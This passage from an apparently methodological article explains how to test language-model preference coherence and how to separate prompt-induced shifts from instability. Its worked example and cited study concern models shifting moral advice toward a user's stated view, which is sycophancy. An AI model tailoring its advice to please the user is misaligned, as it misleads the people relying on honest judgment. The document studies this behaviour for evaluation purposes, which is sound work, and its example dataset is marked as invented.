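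Requiring that a curve never falls is a severe test for a noisy chooser. Each point on the curve combines 20 trials, so its standard error would be 11 percentage points if the trials were independent and the true rate were near 50%. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing curve with rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. A chooser with those true rates would be coherent, but its observed curve would pass only about 40% of the time.

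The test is also lenient toward curves that don't move. A model that chose the ladder outcome every time, or never, would pass. So would a model that always picked the first option, because reversing the order would give it a rate of 50% at every step. The published scores suggest that this matters:

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a clear upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
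| GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Among these four models, those with more upward trends also had more falls. At least 22% of Opus 4.6's curves passed without a clear trend, so its high score partly reflects choices that the improvements did not change. Because flat curves can pass, it is also harder to compare models of different sizes. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. This is evidence that coherence does not simply rise with size, but the two models may also have had different numbers of flat curves.

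### What temperature 0 settles

Ajayi and colleagues ran the trials at temperature 0, so the objection about sampling noise mostly doesn't apply. Without reasoning, the ten trials in each order should nearly always agree, so 20 trials provide little more information than two. Most rates should then be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the researchers report that most were close to 0% or 100%. When the model reasons before answering, rounding differences have more chances to change the answer.

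But temperature 0 can also make a tiny change in a near-tie look like a complete reversal. If a model is almost evenly divided between a generator and a bicycle, one awkward phrase in the description of a better generator could lower the observed rate of choosing the generator from 100% to 0%. To tell near-ties from real contradictions, a tester needs to know how large the reversals are in the underlying probabilities. The paper defines two checks for statistically reliable reversals but gives no results for either. At temperature 0, those checks would also treat repeated answers as independent evidence.

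The 97.3% accuracy in direct comparisons may still be compatible with near-ties. In a Thurstonian model with equal variances, an outcome that nearly always beats its weaker version should also do much better than that version against a closely matched rival, but only if the utilities vary independently. Two sentences about the same generator probably share most of the influences that make a model favour or reject generators, so their utilities would tend to vary together. Those influences cancel when the model compares the two generators, but affect its choice when it compares either one with a bicycle.

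People can be in a similar position. Someone torn between a kayak and a bicycle would prefer the same kayak with a better paddle, yet might still be torn between that improved kayak and the bicycle. Philosophers distinguish this from indifference, because if the two original options were equal in value, any improvement to one should settle the choice. Some ladder failures may therefore occur because the model has no settled way to compare the outcomes.

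### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that inconsistent choices can come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses each of these in a third of its runs:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
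| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |

Across runs, option A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Each run ranks the three options consistently, but the totals form a cycle.

To look for this in real models, the researchers used a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two outcomes. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Their choices broke the rule more often than they would if each model had a single ranking with uniform noise. This happened even when the researchers held the prompt and the order of options fixed, so neither wording nor position fully explains the violations.

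However, the rule holds only if the noise is similar for every item. The earlier $10 example violates it. Given the rates of 69% and 93%, the rule requires the model to choose lower poverty over $10 at least 93% of the time, but it did so only 80% of the time. A single Thurstonian ranking with unequal variances explained all three rates. Chawla and colleagues have therefore ruled out a simpler model than the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

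A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-back choices better than a single ranking did. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is stronger evidence for the proposal, though the single ranking again lacked separate variances. On moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma broke the stricter rule there too, so breaking it doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several rankings.

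A model may also produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. The researchers interpret this as structured confusion about particular facts. On moral questions, different rankings might instead come from different characters that the model can adopt. If so, one ranking should govern many choices within a conversation, but the researchers made each comparison in a separate request, so their study cannot test this.

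### When models may decline to choose

A forced choice doesn't show whether a model has any preference between the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picked "A" whichever order they came in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". They interpret this as a learned way to express indifference. As evidence, they show that utilities fit the models' choices better when the two orders are averaged, which counts "always A" as an even split.

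Averaging would improve the fit just as well if the models had a response-form bias. In the logit model described earlier, suppose a model leans toward an outcome by 0.2 and toward the first option by 3. It would choose the outcome 96% of the time when it came first and 6% when it came second. The average of 51% would look like indifference even though the model had a slight preference. Both explanations fit near-ties, and neither implies that the model lacks preferences on other pairs.

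In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from direct questions about which of two values mattered more, and the revealed ranking came from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions, the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing.

| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the two rankings |
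|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely between models |
| Only in the direct questions | Higher; for Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row suggests that forced answers to direct questions include many weak preferences that poorly predict what a model will do. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the rankings used only comparisons in which the model picked one option over the other.

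The collapse in the third row is harder to interpret. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model answered 90% of the direct questions neutrally, only about 12 pairs would remain for ranking all sixteen. Neutral answers to the dilemmas also left less information for the revealed ranking. A low correlation may therefore mean that too few decisions remained, rather than that the model's values and choices conflict. Between 48.2% and 100% of replies to the direct questions were neutral, which is evidence that many forced rankings overstate how settled a model's priorities are.

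### Indifference and dependence on context

"Equal preference" and "depends" describe different dispositions, although Mahajan and colleagues count both as neutral. Gemma 3 4B chose "equal preference" about 70% of the time, which is consistent with indifference unless the model is just biased toward that label. Qwen3 8B mostly answered "depends" to the direct questions. This is consistent with a preference that varies with context, since someone can reasonably rank privacy above truthfulness in one situation and below it in another. It could also be a habit of cautious wording. If the preference does vary with context, the model should choose consistently once the dilemma supplies the missing details.

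The same distinction applies to the effects of writing tasks. An indifferent model might choose differently in a vlog and a news article, but indifference wouldn't explain why it favours the Global South in one task and the Global North in another. The shifts shared by all five of Trhlik and colleagues' models therefore fit context-conditioned choices much better than indifference. When a model always picks the first or last option, its choices fit indifference or a position bias.

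Neither context-conditioned preferences nor indifference explains the ladder failures well. The failures occurred without a change of task, and a truly indifferent model should respond to an improvement. Near-ties and outcomes that are hard to compare are more likely explanations. The evidence that a model has several rankings also comes from fixed prompts, so if those rankings are real, something other than the task must determine which one the model uses on each run.

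## How to design a study that separates the two

To separate a shift from instability, a study has to vary the wording, the direction of the cue and the run independently. If all the data come from one wording or one cue, no later analysis can make up for it. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a user's stated preference changes a model's moral advice. The tester can proceed in this order:

1. State which prompt changes should leave the answer alone, and check that every wording keeps to that rule.
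2. Write many wordings of each framing, rewording the cue as well as the question.
3. Give every cue an opposite, and add a matched control with the cue removed.
4. Ask in more than one answer format, and balance the order of the options in each.
5. Run every prompt at least twice, at the temperature people will use.
6. Choose and sort the questions with one set of runs, and measure changes with another.
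7. Estimate the shift and the spread separately, using tests chosen in advance.

A mistake at the first step can change the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing compared several wordings of the instructions for MMLU questions. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded that wording, and differences among the remaining four accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score. Keeping it and scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

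Romanou and colleagues checked their edits by having a model judge 100 examples of each kind on each test and having three experts label a sample of the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit kept all the crucial information. For moral questions, a study also needs to check that the new wording doesn't add a reason for either verdict.

### Why wordings matter more than reruns

Suppose a tester writes *J* wordings and runs each one *K* times. If *T* is the prompt variance and *W* is the mean sampling variance, the variance of the estimated average is

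*T*/*J* + *W*/(*JK*)

More reruns shrink only the second term. Take a question that the model answers with A half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings. Then *T* is 0.0225 and *W* is 0.2275. The tester could spend 100 calls in several ways:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.058 |
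| 50 | 2 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 |

Running one wording a hundred times gives an accurate estimate for that wording, but the wording may be far from typical. Even with unlimited reruns, the estimate of the average across wordings would have a standard error of 0.15.

Running each of 100 wordings once gives the most precise average, but the tester then can't tell prompt variance from sampling variance. Separating them requires at least two runs per wording, and more runs help if the wording effect is weak. Feng and colleagues calculate that doubling the runs per wording halves the smallest wording effect a study can reliably detect, while doubling the number of wordings reduces it by only about 30%. Their result applies to a fixed set of wordings, so a tester who wants to generalize to new ones still needs many wordings.

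### How many answers a study needs

To detect a change from probability *p* to probability *q* with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level), each framing needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

independent answers. For a move from 50% to 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A move from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560.

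Answers to the same wording are not independent, so the requirement is higher. With the prompt variance above and five runs per wording, the tester would need about 105 wordings of each framing, or 525 calls per framing. With only 20 wordings of each, no number of reruns would be enough, because differences between wordings alone would give the estimated shift a standard error of 4.7 points. The smallest shift a study can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or about 13 points here.

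Pairing can greatly reduce these numbers. If the tester asks each wording of the question both with and without the cue, any effect of the wording common to both versions cancels out. Wang shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing. Comparing them problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each, lowers that to 2–4 points.

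The number of questions matters too. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to shifts, so a tester with 525 answers about one dilemma can draw a conclusion about that dilemma but not about moral advice in general.

### Correcting the spread between wordings

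Wordings appear to differ even when they have no effect, because each average comes from only a few runs. Suppose a model answers A with probability 50% under all 20 wordings, and the tester runs each five times. The expected variance of the averages is 0.25/5, or 0.05, although the true prompt variance is zero. That is more than twice the real prompt variance in the earlier example.

The correction is to subtract the variance that reruns would produce by themselves:

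estimated *T* = (variance of the wording averages) − (mean of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*K* − 1))

Here *p̂* is the observed share of A answers for one wording, and the first variance divides by *J* − 1. The second term divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K* because *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is on average slightly smaller than the true *p*(1 − *p*). The estimate can be slightly negative when wording has little effect. A tester who averages over many questions should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zero would raise the average.

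Adding questions does not remove the bias. In Wang's tests, which used five answers per mathematics problem, the uncorrected estimate of a similar variance still had a typical error of 70% with 2,000 problems.

Feng and colleagues tested the correction by giving a model identical prompts under different labels, so the true prompt variance was zero. With two runs per prompt, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. In a comparison of two models, Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before the correction (0.025 against 0.019) but was less sensitive after it (0.005 against 0.018). Qwen's answers varied more between runs, and the uncorrected method had counted part of that variation as an effect of wording.

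### Using a pilot study to allocate calls

Generalizability theory is a method from psychological testing for deciding how to spend a limited number of measurements. A small pilot study estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as questions, wordings and reruns. The tester then calculates how precise other designs would be before running them. If *N* questions all appear under the same *V* wordings, with *R* runs of each, a simplified version of the formula is

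Var(average) = *σ*²question/*N* + *σ*²wording/*V* + *σ*²interaction/(*NV*) + *σ*²run/(*NVR*)

The interaction term accounts for wordings that affect some questions differently from others. To plan a study of shifts, the tester applies the formula to the change in each answer rather than to the answer itself. The first term then measures how much the shift varies between questions.

Messing applied a fuller version to three kinds of evaluation. On MMLU, most of the variance came from differences between questions, so running every question three times was wasteful. That design had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the one the pilot recommended. The recommended design also had about half the error of one that asked each question once in a single wording, but only at larger budgets. The pool held 200 questions, and once a design had used them all, new wordings were the only useful way to use more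 calls.

The best allocation was different on AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which other models judge the replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. A design with five wordings and eight runs cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much.

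On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, averaging ratings over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. Part of that gain may come from using more judgments per vote. When the judges compared the two replies directly instead of rating them, the gain was only 1.3 points.

Ignoring these sources also makes results look more precise than they are. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. On Chatbot Arena, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Adding comparisons narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording, which could be far from the overall average.

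A pilot on one task is a poor guide to other tasks. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had models rate school lessons and found that the choice of model and prompting method reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. For free-text moral advice scored by other models, the pilot should include several judges, because adding questions doesn't reduce disagreement between judges about how to score a model (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026).

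### Modelling the average and the spread together

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of a framing while allowing wordings to differ from one another. The ordinary version assumes that the spread is the same under every framing, which rules out destabilization from the start. A location-scale model adds equations for the spread. *Fast Estimation and Valid Statistical Inference for Mixed‐Effect Location‐Scale Models* sets out the general form. For a numerical rating *y* from run *k* of wording *j*, with *F* equal to 1 under the new framing and 0 otherwise, it becomes

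*y*ⱼₖ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*F* + *u*ⱼ + *e*ⱼₖ

ln Var(*u*ⱼ) = *α*₀ + *α*₁*F*

ln Var(*e*ⱼₖ) = *η*₀ + *η*₁*F*

The shift is *β*₁. A positive *α*₁ means the framing makes answers vary more across wordings, and a positive *η*₁ means it makes them vary more across reruns. The logarithms keep the variances positive. Because *η*₁ is on a log scale, a value of 0.69 doubles the variance between reruns. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a similar equation for precision, which rises as spread falls. Its coefficient for instruction-tuned models is 1.315, which multiplies the precision by about 3.7.

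When there are only two possible answers, the first equation predicts the logit of the probability of A and has no *e* term. The third equation is unnecessary because the probability already determines the sampling variance, but the equation for differences between wordings is still needed. If the study includes several questions, the model should also let each question have its own shift, since a few questions whose answers reverse can produce the whole average shift.

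### Showing that a framing has no effect

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the framing has almost no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explain how equivalence tests separate these possibilities. The tester first chooses the smallest shift that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift above +5 and the other to rule out a shift below −5. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −5 and +5.

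| 90% interval for the shift | Conclusion with bounds of ±5 points |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | Any shift is too small to matter |
| +1 to +4 | There is a shift, but it is too small to matter |
| −4 to +12 | Inconclusive |
| +7 to +15 | There is a shift large enough to matter |

Ruling out a small shift takes more data than detecting a large one. If the true rate is 50% under both framings, a study needs about 1,700 independent answers per framing to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 5 percentage points of each other.

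The tester must choose the bounds before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports bounds calculated from its own data, so it uses them only to state which effects the data exclude. If a bound is wider than the smallest effect that would matter, the paper counts the result as inconclusive.

A claim that a framing has no effect also needs a bound on the variation between questions, since opposite shifts can cancel out.

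### Baselines and multiple tests

Choosing questions by their baseline answers can create a false shift. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time on every question, and a tester keeps only the questions on which at least nine of ten runs gave A. Those questions will average about 92% in the runs used to select them and 70% in the next runs, even if the prompt stays the same. The 22-point drop would look like a loss of stability. A tester can avoid this by selecting questions with one batch of runs, then comparing runs that use the framing with a fresh batch of control runs. Huang and Zhang did this, using separate screening answers to measure how close each story was.

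A test for a loss of decisiveness also needs a second batch of control runs, because chance alone makes extreme baseline scores less extreme on the next batch. If the framing makes the model less decisive, answers should move closer to 50% under the framing than they do in the second control batch.

Saturation can also distort comparisons between models whose first answers start with different leads. To address this, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) sorts questions into five groups by the size of that lead and compares results within each group.

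A study with several cues, formats and models involves many tests, and some will be significant by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Holm correction addresses this by ranking the *p*-values. The smallest of *m* must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. Huang and Zhang applied it to nine main tests, but they chose those tests after analyzing part of their data, and they acknowledge that the correction does not cover that choice. They also repeated the main comparison on new stories with new wordings, which is a stronger safeguard.

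### A worked example

In this invented dataset, a model chooses between A and B on one dilemma. The tester writes ten wordings and uses each one with no cue, with a user who favours A and with a user who favours B. The cue's wording changes along with the question's. Each prompt gets ten runs, with the options in random order. The table shows how many of the ten answers were A:

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
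|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 70% |
| User favours A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 85% |
| User favours B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 45% |

The tester planned four tests: one for the shift from each of the two cues, one for a shift common to both, and one for a change in the spread of answers.

To estimate the shifts, the tester subtracts the top row from each of the others, wording by wording. The cue toward A raises the share of A answers by 15 points (*p* ≈ 0.012) and the cue toward B lowers it by 25 points (*p* ≈ 0.0005), each with a standard error of 4.8 points. With four tests, the Holm thresholds for the two smallest *p*-values are 0.0125 and 0.0167, so both shifts are significant. For the cue toward B, the tester would have found no effect using only wording 10 and a 50-point drop using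 only wording 8.

The cue toward B seems stronger mostly because of saturation. In logits, the averages are 0.85 with no cue, 1.73 with the cue toward A and −0.20 with the cue toward B. The midpoint of the two cued averages is 0.77, so the push that both cues share is only −0.08, with a 90% interval from roughly −0.6 to +0.4. If the tester had set bounds of ±0.3 for a negligible push, this result would be inconclusive.

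The spread between wordings needs the correction described earlier (figures are rounded):

| | Variance of the wording averages | Expected from reruns | Estimated prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.0244 | 0.0209 | 0.0036 |
| User favours A | 0.0117 | 0.0130 | −0.0013 |
| User favours B | 0.0406 | 0.0234 | 0.0171 |

Wording may matter more when the user favours B, but the data don't establish this. The variance of the averages is 1.7 times as large as with no cue, and with ten wordings the ratio would have to exceed about 4 to be significant.

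The model's answers shifted toward the user's view. A loss of decisiveness can't explain this shift, because the cue toward A moved the answers further from 50%. The finding applies to one dilemma and one answer format, and the tester would need to test more of both before calling it a general tendency.

### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim about a framing | Minimum evidence | What would undermine it |
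|---|---|---|
| The model is unmoved | Intervals for the shift and for the change in spread lie inside bounds set in advance, on questions where answers have room to move | The intervals include zero but are wide, or nearly all answers are close to 0% or 100% |
| Its answers shifted | The average moves by more than wordings and reruns can explain, in the same direction across many wordings; opposite cues show whether it follows the cue | One phrase or a few questions produce the whole change |
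| Its answers destabilized | Answers move toward an even split from both sides by more than in fresh control runs, or the corrected prompt variance rises | A push in one direction, or too few runs per wording, would produce the same pattern |
| The effect is format-bound | It disappears or reverses when the tester changes the labels, order or answer format and keeps the content | It appears equally in free text and on a rating scale |
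| The preference is context-conditioned | Paraphrases agree within each task, and the difference between tasks is larger and keeps its direction under new wordings | Paraphrases within one task differ as much as the tasks do |
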